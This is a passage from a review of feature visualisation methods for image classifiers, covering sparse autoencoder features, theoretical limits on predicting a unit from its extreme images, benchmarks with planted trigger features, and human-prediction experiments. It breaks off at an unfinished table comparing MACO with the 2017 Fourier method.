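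It is less clear which directions to visualise. *Feature Visualization* reports conflicting earlier findings. Szegedy and colleagues found random directions just as meaningful as single neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found neurons to be interpretable more often. In Olah and colleagues' own experience, random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. They chose by hand which random directions to show. If even random directions often give meaningful pictures, a meaningful picture of a direction is weak evidence that the network uses it.

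Sparse autoencoders offer a less arbitrary choice of directions, because the directions have to reconstruct the layer's activations. *SALVE* trained one on the 512 activations just before the output of a ResNet-18 that distinguishes ten ImageNet classes. Each feature is a weighted sum of those activations. Gradient ascent on one feature, with random transformations and penalties on total variation and large pixel values, turned noise first into circles and then into objects with the texture of a golf ball.

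The study also tested whether the classifier uses such features. Weakening the output weights in proportion to the main "church" feature reduced the accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. This is better evidence that the network uses the feature than a clear picture of it would be. But at this late layer most classes have one dominant feature, so a picture of the class score might look much the same as a picture of the feature. The golf ball image also doesn't show that features give clearer images than neurons, because that comparison would require pictures of neurons made in the same way.

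In 2026, Zhou and colleagues compared 100 neurons with 100 features of DINOv3. They generated four images for each with EnergyDPS, and the language model GPT-5.4 rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set showed a shared concept.

| Unit | Mean score | Share scoring above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.90 | 74% |

Both rows used the same sampler, so the large difference between them should mostly come from the choice of unit. But Zhou and colleagues describe the test as a small pilot, and there are other reasons for caution. The mean of 2.90 is exactly what GPT-5.4 gave EnergyDPS in their main study, where the features came from those with high activations. If the pilot reused those features, they had an advantage over neurons picked at random. The ratings also depend on the rater. Four people rated EnergyDPS's images on the same scale in the main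 study, and their averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57.

The score measures clarity, so an accurate set of pictures for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars should score low, because the pictures have no single theme. The result therefore supports the view that features have more unified meanings than neurons, but it doesn't show that either set of pictures is accurate.

Features also depend on the second network that found them. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs until it explained 85% of the variance in the activations it had to reproduce, so the features leave out part of what the layer represents. *SALVE* reports that retraining the network can produce a different set of features, although suppressing a class's main feature had a consistent effect. A clear picture of a feature may reflect one of several possible ways to divide up the same layer.

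### What a maximum allows one to predict

Even when a unit is well chosen, its visualisation may not let a person predict how it responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues analyse this more basic problem mathematically. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns every image an activation between 0 and 1, with pixel values also between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualisation that supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values. A person may apply any rule to this information to predict f(x) for another image x.

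Understanding f here means being able to make predictions about f(x). Geirhos and colleagues consider three levels: predicting f(x) exactly, predicting it within a chosen error, and telling whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum. They call a visualisation reliable only if some prediction rule is guaranteed to succeed for every function that f could be, given what the person knows about it.

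A guess halfway between the lowest and highest activations is never wrong by more than half the range. The central theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any rule and any network function, there is another network function with the same four values for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. The table gives the results for more specific kinds of function.

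| What the person knows about f | Exactly, or within any chosen error? | Closer to maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network, trained or untrained | No | No |
| It consists of flat or sloping linear pieces | No | No |
| It is monotonic: brightening pixels only ever raises it, or only ever lowers it | No | No |
| It is convex: it never rises above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
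| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Two simple functions, adapted from the pair in their proof, show why the image that activates a unit most reveals so little about the unit. Each function gives one unit's response to x, the share of a picture that shows feathers. Both units respond least to a picture without feathers and most to one full of them.

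| Share of feathers, x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 |

A perfect optimiser produces the same picture for both units. But a photograph half filled by a bird barely activates the first unit and almost fully activates the second, so any single prediction for that photograph will be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. Both functions are monotonic and have only two linear pieces, so the problem doesn't require a complicated network.

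A limit on the slope helps if it is strict enough. If the person knew that the activation never changes by more than 1.2 times the change in x, f(0.5) would have to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, which excludes both units. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, in one dimension, the guarantee fails once the limit is at least twice the average slope between the two extreme images. Adversarially robust networks tend to have lower slopes, which is another reason to expect more from their visualisations. However, Geirhos and colleagues were able to alter a robust ResNet-50 so that its visualisations were misleading.

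The result for weighted sums is surprising, because the first-layer unit at the start of this report was also a weighted sum, and its best image revealed all its weights. The difference lies in the constraint. Consider these two units:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂) and f′ = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

If each pixel only has to stay between 0 and 1, both units have their maximum at (1, 0) and their minimum at (0, 1). The best image sets every pixel to one end of its range, so it shows the sign of each weight but not its size. The units still respond differently to other images. On (1, 1), for example, f is 0.9 and f′ is 0.1. If the search instead fixes the norm of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, and allows negative values, the best images are proportional to (0.9, −0.1) for f and (0.1, −0.9) for f′, which distinguishes the units. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that dropping the pixel limits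 or adding regularisation could make weighted sums predictable. For this simple kind of unit, changing the search does make the image more informative.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers only what can be inferred from the extremes. Researchers who have the network can also run it on other images, and one measurement at x = 0.5 would distinguish the two feather units. Finding more maxima is less helpful, because two functions can share five or ten local maxima and still behave very differently close to them. Geirhos and colleagues make this point and note that the same argument applies to the photographs that activate a unit most. A multifaceted or diverse set of pictures therefore has the same limitation, whereas photographs with moderate activations add the kind of information that the extremes lack.

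The guarantee is also very demanding, because a rule fails if it is badly wrong on even one possible input, including coloured static. Geirhos and colleagues say that similar results hold for average errors, but with constants that depend on the number of dimensions. For an image with 150,528 values, those constants could make the results very weak.

In the row for trained networks, "trained" means only that the function minimises the expected error on some dataset, which can be chosen to suit the proof. The proof uses inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space, which for images would be almost all static, with labels that make the awkward function correct. Training on photographs may rule out many such functions, but the theorem doesn't take this into account.

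Borowski and colleagues' participants did better than chance with optimised images, which suggests that real units are more predictable than the theorem guarantees, although using photographs with extreme activations made the task easier. Geirhos and colleagues reply that a rule which works for one function must fail for another of the same kind, and that nobody currently knows in advance which kind of function a unit is. They add that an observer who beats chance on some functions would do worse than chance on others. This is true across all possible functions, but trained networks need not contain the unfavourable ones. If training rarely produces them, people will rarely be misled by assuming that a unit is predictable.

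Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that how often training produces such functions is an open question, but they argue that the functions in their examples are simple enough for a network to learn during ordinary training.

They also looked for a link between simplicity and interpretability in 84 units of GoogLeNet. For each unit, they started from 20 strongly activating photographs, ran 512 steps of gradient ascent, and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. If a unit computed just a weighted sum of the pixels, its gradient would not turn at all. Units whose gradients turned less at the start of the search were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36, but the link weakened when they included later steps. They also measured how far the search path strayed from a straight line, and found no significant correlation with interpretability (0.02).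 They call the evidence preliminary, and suggest training networks to be more linear to see whether that makes their units easier to understand.

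## Whether the images use the network's normal processing and recover known features

Researchers can check a visualisation against what they know about the network, although it can't guarantee good predictions about a unit. They can compare the activations it produces with those produced by photographs (the processing test) or see whether it shows a known feature (the recovery test).

### Comparing paths through the network

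Geirhos and colleagues first built networks whose visualisations do not match their behaviour on natural images. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary network, Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), by visualising its class scores with the 2017 Fourier method. Class scores suit this test because training ties each one to a known class.

To compare two images, the researchers took all the activations that each produces in a layer and computed Spearman's rank correlation. This compares the order of the activations and ignores their size, so a visualisation doesn't score worse merely because it activates everything more strongly. They then put the result on a scale set by photographs:

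score = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_vis is the average correlation between visualisations and photographs of the same class, r_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. If r_same were 0.30, r_diff 0.20 and r_vis 0.21, the score would be 0.1.

Comparing all the photographs in ImageNet's validation set at all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years, so Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random, made ten visualisations for each, and compared a fraction of the possible pairs. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

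Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the score stayed close to 0, meaning that a visualisation of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza is. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, showed the same pattern. The rise is weak evidence of normal processing, because the search maximises a value computed from the last layers, and different processing in earlier layers can produce similar activations there.

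Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges. But the low scores also occur in layers that *Feature Visualization* described as responding to parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

I think the scores support a slightly weaker conclusion. The correlation compares activations position by position, so a picture with cat faces scattered across it would match photographs of a single cat poorly even if it activated all the right channels. A picture that shows only what raises the class score also lacks the backgrounds that photographs of a class often share, which lowers its correlation even though leaving them out is a virtue. Still, a picture full of cat parts should resemble cat photographs at least a little more than pizza photographs,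 and through most of the network these pictures did not.

A reviewer asked whether the visualisations failed only because they are unlike the network's training images. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the photographs in the two baselines with images from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes, but standard networks are 10 to 15 percentage points less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside the ImageNet classes. In both collections, two photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activations than a visualisation and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. Unfamiliar photographs therefore don't have this problem, although the visualisations may be far more unfamiliar than anything in NINCO.

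A misleading picture can also pass the test. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would score well, although the unit does not respond to the cow.

They tested one visualisation method on one network and recommend that anyone who proposes a new method run the same comparison. Fel and colleagues' plausibility score also uses activations inside the network, but it has no baseline from unrelated photographs, so we can't tell from MACO's better score whether its images would pass that comparison.

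### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds to this result with a search that starts from a photograph and tries to stay on the photograph's path. The method maximises

s(T(x)) − λ‖a(T(x)) − a(T(x₀))‖

where x₀ is the photograph, T is a random transformation and a(x) is the list of activations in a chosen layer. Both images go through the same transformation, so a shift or a crop does not count as a difference between them. The search stores the image as scaled Fourier coefficients, as in the 2017 method, and averages over 16 transformations at each step.

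Many earlier methods that start from a photograph penalise the distance from it in pixel values, which leaves room for faint patterns. Suppose a row of four grey pixels has the value 0.5, a lighter row has the value 0.6, and a striped row alternates between them (0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6). In pixel values, the grey row is 0.20 from the lighter row but only 0.14 from the striped one. A layer that computes the differences between neighbouring pixels gives zeros for both plain rows, so the distance between them is 0, while the striped row is 0.17 from either. Early layers of image classifiers contain many such edge detectors, so a penalty on distance in those layers penalises faint stripes more. In the researchers' pictures, the pixel penalty produced a faint pattern over the whole image, while the penalty on an early layer confined the visible changes to the relevant objects. A penalty on a late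 layer allowed distortions, because late layers are insensitive to many visible differences.

The search settings also mattered. Optimising pixels directly produced adversarial noise. MACO, with the strength of each wave taken from the photograph, gave slightly noisier pictures with less contrast than the Fourier coordinates, and the researchers think it constrained the search too much. A learning rate that works when starting from noise can be too large when starting from a photograph, since the first few steps may move the image too far from the photograph for it to return.

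To test the paths, the researchers took 1,751 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, all correctly classified by Inception-V1. They ran 100 steps from each photograph towards its own class, with λ set to 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. They measured the Pearson correlation between the activations of each result and those of the photographs in its class, excluding the one it started from.

Images grown from noise again had low correlations in most layers. The accentuated photographs had much higher correlations. At moderate values of λ, their activations correlated more with those of real photographs than the activations of real photographs did with one another. The paper calls this "super-natural".

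A simple model shows how an image can score higher than real photographs. Suppose a photograph's activations in a layer are the sum of a part c, shared by all photographs of the class, and a part e, unique to that photograph, and that both parts vary equally. Two photographs then have a correlation of 0.5. If the search doubles the shared part of one photograph, giving 2c + e, its correlation with the others rises to 2/√10, or 0.63. Exaggerating a class feature should therefore produce a score above that of real photographs, so such a score doesn't mean that the image is more natural than a photograph.

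The comparison with noise also favours accentuation, because an accentuated image starts out with all the activations of a real photograph of the class. It would score as well as photographs do even if the search changed nothing. The runs without the penalty (λ = 0) are more informative. They started from the same photographs, but their paths moved away from those of natural images towards those of ordinary visualisations, so the penalty was needed to keep the paths close to natural ones. When λ was very large, the results stayed close to natural images in the early layers but scored lower in the later ones, because the penalty limited how much the search could strengthen the class.

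So a search can raise a unit's activation while keeping to a fairly normal path through the network, at least when it starts from a photograph that already shows the class. The result explains less than an ordinary visualisation is meant to explain, because it concerns only one photograph, and the evidence is what the search changed in it. For the unit that responds to grass, the search might strengthen the grass and leave the cow alone, which would be more helpful than a realistic picture of both.

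The changes can also mislead. When the researchers started from a photograph of an iguana and maximised the class scores that the iguana lowered most, features of a school bus appeared in the picture, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the original. Conversely, a photograph already at a local peak hardly changes, even though it contains the feature. The researchers therefore fade the picture according to a map of how much each region of the original contributed to the unit's activation. They scale the map by contributions across many photographs, so a photograph without the feature can come out entirely blank.

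They also used the method to study the network's mistakes. In a photograph of a barber shop that the network had classified as a truck, the method turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In a photograph of archery classified as a chainsaw, it turned orange-tipped arrows into the saw's handle and their grey shafts into its blade. The curtain and the arrows plausibly explain the mistakes, and covering them and running the network again would test this.

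A further check replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. The pictures changed, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned. When many layers were random, the penalty dominated and the photograph did not change.

### Curve detectors

A picture can produce similar activations without showing the right feature, as in the cow on grass example. If a unit seems to compute something simple, researchers can test that interpretation directly. Cammarata and colleagues did this in two studies (2020 and 2021) of Inception-V1 neurons whose visualisations show curves.

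They checked the visualisations against tuning curves, which record how a neuron's activation changes as a drawn curve turns through different angles. A single picture shows the angle the neuron prefers but not how quickly the response falls at other angles. They also examined the weights, because a neuron that detects an arc should receive positive weights from earlier neurons that detect pieces of that arc at the right positions and angles. Finally, they set the weights of a small circuit by hand, following their explanation, to test whether it behaved like the original. A visualisation that agrees with all three kinds of evidence is far more trustworthy than one that only looks like a curve. But curves are easy to draw and measure, and few units in later layers allow tests of this kind.

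### Planted features

Researchers who plant a feature in a network don't have to work out what a unit does. Casper and colleagues used their 12 planted features to compare nine ways of synthesising or selecting images. Four of the features are patches, such as a smiley that makes the network label an image "bullfrog". Another four are styles, such as repainting the whole image to look like jaguar fur, and the other four are everyday objects.

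For each planted feature, the researchers used each method to generate 100 images aimed at the wrong answer that the feature triggers, and kept the ten that scored best on that method's objective. They showed these ten to 100 people, with a separate group for each method, and asked them to pick the planted feature from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Four of the methods were versions of feature visualisation. They maximised either the class score or the ten neurons in the layer before it that raised the class score most when their activations were doubled. They stored the image either as Fourier coefficients or in a CPPN, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. With a CPPN, the search adjusts the small network's weights.

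The other methods search for additions to an image that change the network's prediction. TABOR penalises larger additions. The adversarial patch method optimises a patch's pixels so that it works on many photographs and in many positions. Robust feature-level adversaries are similar patches made with an image generator, by either altering its internal activations or retraining it. SNAFUE starts from such synthetic patches, finds pieces of natural images that produce similar activations, and keeps the pieces that change the network's prediction most reliably.

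The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four features of each kind and over all 12.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Class score, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Class score, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
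| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator, altered activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator, retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Images from all nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The two rows for the class score bear most directly on the value of a better search, because they have the same target in the same network but differ in how they store the image. People did no better than guessing with Fourier coefficients, but were right three times as often with a CPPN. The default settings may have suited one kind of storage better than the other, but the result is still clear evidence that how the image is stored can determine whether a visualisation reveals a feature.

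Results varied widely around the average. With the CPPN, 97% of people identified the smiley and 83% the fork, but only 4% identified the donut and 1% the strawberry. If people had been guessing, one or no correct answers out of 100 would occur about once in 40,000 surveys, so the strawberry images must have led people towards a wrong option. Someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell misleading images like these from accurate ones like the smiley's. Part of the reason may be that the strawberry works only on photographs of red wolves. The patch methods could place their patches on such photographs, but feature visualisation has no background photograph. That can't be the whole reason, because the green star works only on photographs of wallets and 73% of people identified it.

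The two generator methods show how much a single result can depend on the search. 98% of people identified the fork from images made by altering the generator's activations, but only 1% did from images made by retraining the generator. For the strawberry, the figures were 10% and 69% respectively. Casper and colleagues recommend using several methods together for this reason. Showing people the images from all nine methods gave the highest average, 49%, but its lead over the best single method, at 47%, was not statistically significant.

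The generator methods may succeed partly because they look for something that can override the content of a photograph, which is what a planted feature does. A picture of the bullfrog score that shows a bullfrog would count as a failure here, though it can be accurate, since the network learned that class mostly from photographs of bullfrogs. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method finds hidden faults, and a method that fails it may still show what a class score usually responds to.

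Visualising inner neurons worked less well than visualising the class score, at least with a CPPN. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a planted feature through a pattern across several neurons, and that pictures of single neurons include many distracting details.

No method worked well for styles. Either the searches failed to find them, or the network relies on aspects of a style that people can't recognise in a picture.

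Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with CLIP, using it to match the images to the same eight options. Its average confidence in the right answer was between 6% and 21% for all nine methods, and people were more accurate and more consistent. This is a reason to be cautious about VITAL's CLIP scores.

The test is easier than searching for a real fault because planted features tend to have unusually strong effects and the participants only had to choose from a list. The test covered 12 features in one network, so the results may also depend on which features the researchers chose.

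### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to improve on these results. Entrants had to beat the 49% with ten images or captions per feature. They could also try to name four other features in the same network that the organisers had kept secret.

MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists the results of four entries. Yun and colleagues' RFLA-Gen2 came first and set a new record. It modifies the method that retrains a generator by training the generator several times, keeping the patches that most reliably change the network's answer, and discouraging patches that look like the target class. FEUD came second. It optimises a patch, uses CLIP to describe it in words, and gives the patch and the description to a diffusion model, which produces a clearer version. The third entry, TextCAVs, makes no images.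 It converts the name of a concept into a direction in the network's activations and measures how much a small move in that direction raises the class score.

The secret features were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, which made the network output the labels "lawn mower", "drum", "coho salmon" and "punching bag", respectively. A fifth entrant used SNAFUE for this part. The table shows what each entrant guessed.

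| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so two methods found all four. Both compared the altered network with one that had no planted features. That is a large advantage, because a concept that affects only the altered network is probably the planted one. But someone looking for faults in an ordinary network has no faultless copy to compare it with.

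Some of the wrong guesses are informative. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves belong with a punching bag. SNAFUE may have found features that the network connects with those classes, but not the ones the organisers planted.

Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the contest, but FEUD did not set the record or find the carrot. The organisers conclude that at least one method can now help people find each planted patch and object, but that no method can yet help them find the styles.

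Prototype Generation, by Tagade and Rumbelow, is the entry closest to ordinary feature visualisation. It optimises pixels directly, with random transformations and only weak penalties on high frequencies, and rewards differences between the images in a set. Tagade and Rumbelow want the images to follow natural paths through the network, which Geirhos and colleagues' test measures. They guessed three of the four secret features correctly, but came fourth in the test with human participants.

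They found that maximising the logit tended to hide the planted features behind the stronger natural features of the class, so they switched to an objective based on cosine similarity. One such objective divides the target class's logit by the length of the vector of all the logits. Suppose a picture of a frog has logits of 10 for "bullfrog" and 9 for another kind of frog, a smiley has logits of 6 and 1 for the same classes, and all other logits are zero. The frog has the higher "bullfrog" logit, but the smiley has the higher ratio, at 0.99 compared with 0.74. Even with the new objective, natural features dominated many of their images.

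This suggests that the two tests conflict. An image that the network processes like an ordinary bullfrog photograph will show a bullfrog, but the smiley raises the same score through different processing. A method that produces only normally processed images could therefore miss the planted feature for the same reason that it passes the processing test.

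## Whether the images help people predict what a unit responds to

A person can look at an image that passes the processing test and still have no idea how strongly the next photograph will activate the unit. The prediction test measures this directly, by comparing people's guesses about new photographs with the unit's actual activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines a simple score for such experiments:

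utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

The subtraction matters because people can sometimes guess well without any explanation.

### Choosing between two photographs

In each trial of Borowski and colleagues' test, participants saw nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They also saw two photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and picked the one they thought activated the unit strongly. The units were channels from many layers of Inception-V1. The reference images were either generated with the 2017 Fourier method or taken from ImageNet.

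The ten people in the first experiment were right in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were right in close to 50% of trials, so optimised images raised accuracy by about 32 points and photographs by about 42. People were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

In a second experiment, 23 people answered correctly in 72% of trials with optimised images and 91% with photographs. If we assume that people either knew the answer or guessed with a 50% chance of being right, they knew it in 64% of trials with optimised images in the first experiment and 44% in the second. With photographs, they knew it in 84% and 82%. Photographs helped more in both experiments, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

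The second experiment also varied the number of reference images. With a single strongly activating image, people were right 64% of the time if it was optimised and 73% if it was a photograph. Showing all 18 images instead of one raised accuracy by 8 percentage points for optimised images and 18 for photographs. Perhaps extra photographs help more because they differ in most things except what the unit responds to, while optimised images tend to repeat one pattern.

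Borowski and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on who took part or which units they saw. People with experience of such networks did no better than others. Participants did slightly better on units that looked particularly interpretable than on random ones, but the difference was not significant. Photographs helped more than visualisations in most layers. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph, and could not tell how they had done it.

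### Covering part of a photograph

People can get these trials right for the wrong reason. In the earlier example, the unit responds to grass rather than cows. If the reference photographs and the strongly activating new photograph all show cows on grass, someone who thinks the unit detects cows will choose correctly every time.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which this mistake would lead to wrong answers. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a plain 90×90-pixel square, placed to lower the activation as much as possible in one copy and to keep it as high as possible in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For the grass unit, they would need to know that covering the cow barely lowers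 the activation. If optimised images isolate what causes the activation, as their supporters say, they should help more here than photographs, which also show whatever usually accompanies the cause.

The study had five groups of 50 online participants. Each person completed 18 main trials, covering nine layers and two branches of Inception-V1. One group saw optimised images, one saw photographs, and one saw four optimised images with five photographs. A fourth saw photographs blurred except for the patch that most affected the unit's activation, and the fifth saw no reference images. The table compares three of these groups with Borowski and colleagues' first experiment.

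| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimised images | 82% | 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

People were also right 66% to 67% of the time with the mixed and blurred sets. All four kinds of reference image were therefore about equally useful, with a utility of at most 8 points. Someone who always chose the copy with the main object uncovered, without looking at any reference images, would have been right 63% of the time.

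Photographs lost their advantage in this task. We would expect this if they had helped people recognise a similar scene without showing them which part of it mattered. Testing people online is unlikely to explain the difference, because Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the two-photograph task online with some of the original units, and photographs again helped people more.

Optimised images did not give people the expected advantage. But this is weak evidence that all the reference images contain equally useful information. People did no better with the blurred photographs, even though these showed exactly where the important patch was. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. Something besides the reference images may have limited everyone's accuracy. For example, a square of fixed size can miss part of what matters,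 and in some trials the two copies produced similar activations. People tended to do better when the difference in activation was larger.

Participants also agreed only moderately with one another. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, never exceeded 0.40. People who had seen optimised images were relatively inconsistent with one another, so they may have drawn different conclusions from the same images.

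### Newer networks and harder choices

Both studies used the network for which researchers had developed the 2017 recipe. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the two-photograph task again to test nine networks, from GoogLeNet (another name for Inception-V1), with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. They chose 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people per unit. About 76,000 answers passed all the quality checks.

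The researchers could not use the same search settings for every network, so they stopped each search once the image reached a set relative activation and adjusted the strength of the diversity term automatically. They made no optimised images for vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to do so.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks. Optimised images helped less than photographs in every network where the study used them, and they tended to help less the more accurately a network classified images. The trend may be due to the units in the more accurate networks, but it may also be due to the method used to make the images, much of which came from earlier work on GoogLeNet.

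The study included a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which earlier work had shown to produce much clearer visualisations. People did significantly better with this network's optimised images than with those of an ordinary ResNet-50, so the clearer images were also more informative here, although the two sets explain different networks. Even for the adversarially trained network, photographs helped far more than optimised images.

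These results all come from photographs at the extremes of a unit's range. For an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained with CLIP, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested photographs around the 99th percentile of activation, keeping the reference images the same. Accuracy with optimised reference images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with reference photographs also dropped sharply. Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's behaviour at the extremes does not necessarily show how it behaves elsewhere, and in this experiment people already had trouble with photographs in about the top 1%.

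The harder task would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at its maximum and another at the 99th percentile. The researchers found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and a smooth tail, with no separate group of strongly activating images. This makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out. If a unit responds strongly to cats and somewhat less to cars, the two sets of activations can overlap and still form one smooth tail.

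### Replacing the participants with a measure of similarity

Human trials are expensive, and the 2023 study cost about $12,000. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) repeated its trials on a computer. For each new photograph, the program finds the most similar of the nine strongly activating reference images and uses that similarity to make its choice. The paper used photographs as references because people had consistently done worse with optimised images.

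In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, turned this idea into a score for each unit. They measured similarity with DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgements of how alike two images are. For a new photograph q, the program calculates

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strong references − average similarity to the weak ones

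and then the probability of a correct choice,

p = σ(α(Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)))

Here q₊ is the photograph that activates the unit strongly and q₋ is the one that activates it weakly. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α controls how confident the program is. Suppose q₊ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q₋ has 0.3 and 0.4. Then Δ is 0.3 for q₊ and −0.1 for q₋, so the program favours the correct photograph. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials.

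The two programs differ in how they handle units that respond to several things. If five of the nine references show cats and four show cars, a new picture of a cat might have a similarity of 0.8 to each cat and 0.2 to each car. The earlier program would use the best match, 0.8, while the 2024 score would use the average, 0.53. The 2024 score may therefore be low for a unit with two clear meanings, even if a person could learn both from the references.

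Across the units in the 2023 study, the score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy. Because people's accuracy on each unit was estimated from a limited number of answers, even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82. Across networks, the correlation was 0.98. To test whether the score could predict accuracy on new units, Zimmermann and colleagues picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring untested units in GoogLeNet and the same numbers in ResNet-50, and recruited 236 new participants. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

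The program compares only whole pictures, so it does not identify which part of a photograph activates the unit. If resemblance alone predicts people's accuracy almost as well as the noise allows, people may also be succeeding mostly by spotting resemblances. They could be using other clues that correlate with resemblance, but they can score highly without knowing what causes the activation.

Zimmermann and colleagues used the automated score to examine more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. These results use photographs as references, and the researchers note that other explanation methods may need different settings. They also hope that people will optimise for interpretability now that it is easy to measure. This could be risky for a visualisation method, because optimising for the score would favour images that resemble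 the photographs with the strongest activations. For the grass unit, adding cows to the images would raise the score.

### Whether photographs have an unfair advantage

Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection that photographs help people more than optimised images do because the test images are photographs too. They replied that people mainly want explanations of how networks handle natural inputs. They also pointed out that supporters of optimised images see it as an advantage that these images don't have to follow natural statistics, because this should let them show more precisely what a unit detects. If so, optimised images should also help people predict how a unit responds to natural images.

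The reply is right that someone who wants to guess which of two very different photographs activates a unit should look at other photographs. But this does not show that photographs explain the unit more accurately, since a person who mistakes the grass unit for a cow detector also gets a perfect score. The task with covered copies used photographs too, and the advantage disappeared there. The advantage therefore probably arises because people can solve the two-photograph task by comparing whole scenes, rather than because the test images are natural.

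The choice of method also depends on the purpose, because a method can be worse for predicting responses to photographs but better for finding a fault. Photographs of bullfrogs would help someone predict the bullfrog score on most ordinary photographs, but they would not reveal the smiley patch that Casper and colleagues had planted. Nearly everyone could identify the patch from optimised images stored in a CPPN.

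Fel and colleagues suggest that optimised images have done badly partly because they lack realism. Researchers could test this by using methods that produce more realistic images in the two-photograph task, but any improvement could again come from the images' closer resemblance to the test photographs. The covered-copy task would be more informative because both copies show the same scene.

### MACO compared with the 2017 method

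Fel and colleagues used a version of the covered-copy task to compare images made with the 2017 Fourier method and with MACO. They analysed answers from 174 people in four groups, which saw Fourier images, MACO images with the transparency mask, MACO images without it, or no visualisations. Each participant completed 57 trials, covering the same 19 classes in each of VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT. The classes included broccoli, a computer mouse and three breeds of dog.

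In a pilot with 42 people, the researchers placed the squares as in the 2021 study. Even participants without visualisations were right 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore kept the square that lowered the activation most, but put the other on a different object or on another part of the same object.

They report differences in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. The table gives each group's advantage over the group without visualisations. The value for the Fourier method follows from their other comparisons. The last column shows what the differences would mean if people without visualisations were right 60% of the time.

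| Images | Advantage in log-odds | Accuracy if it was 60% without images |
|---|---|---|
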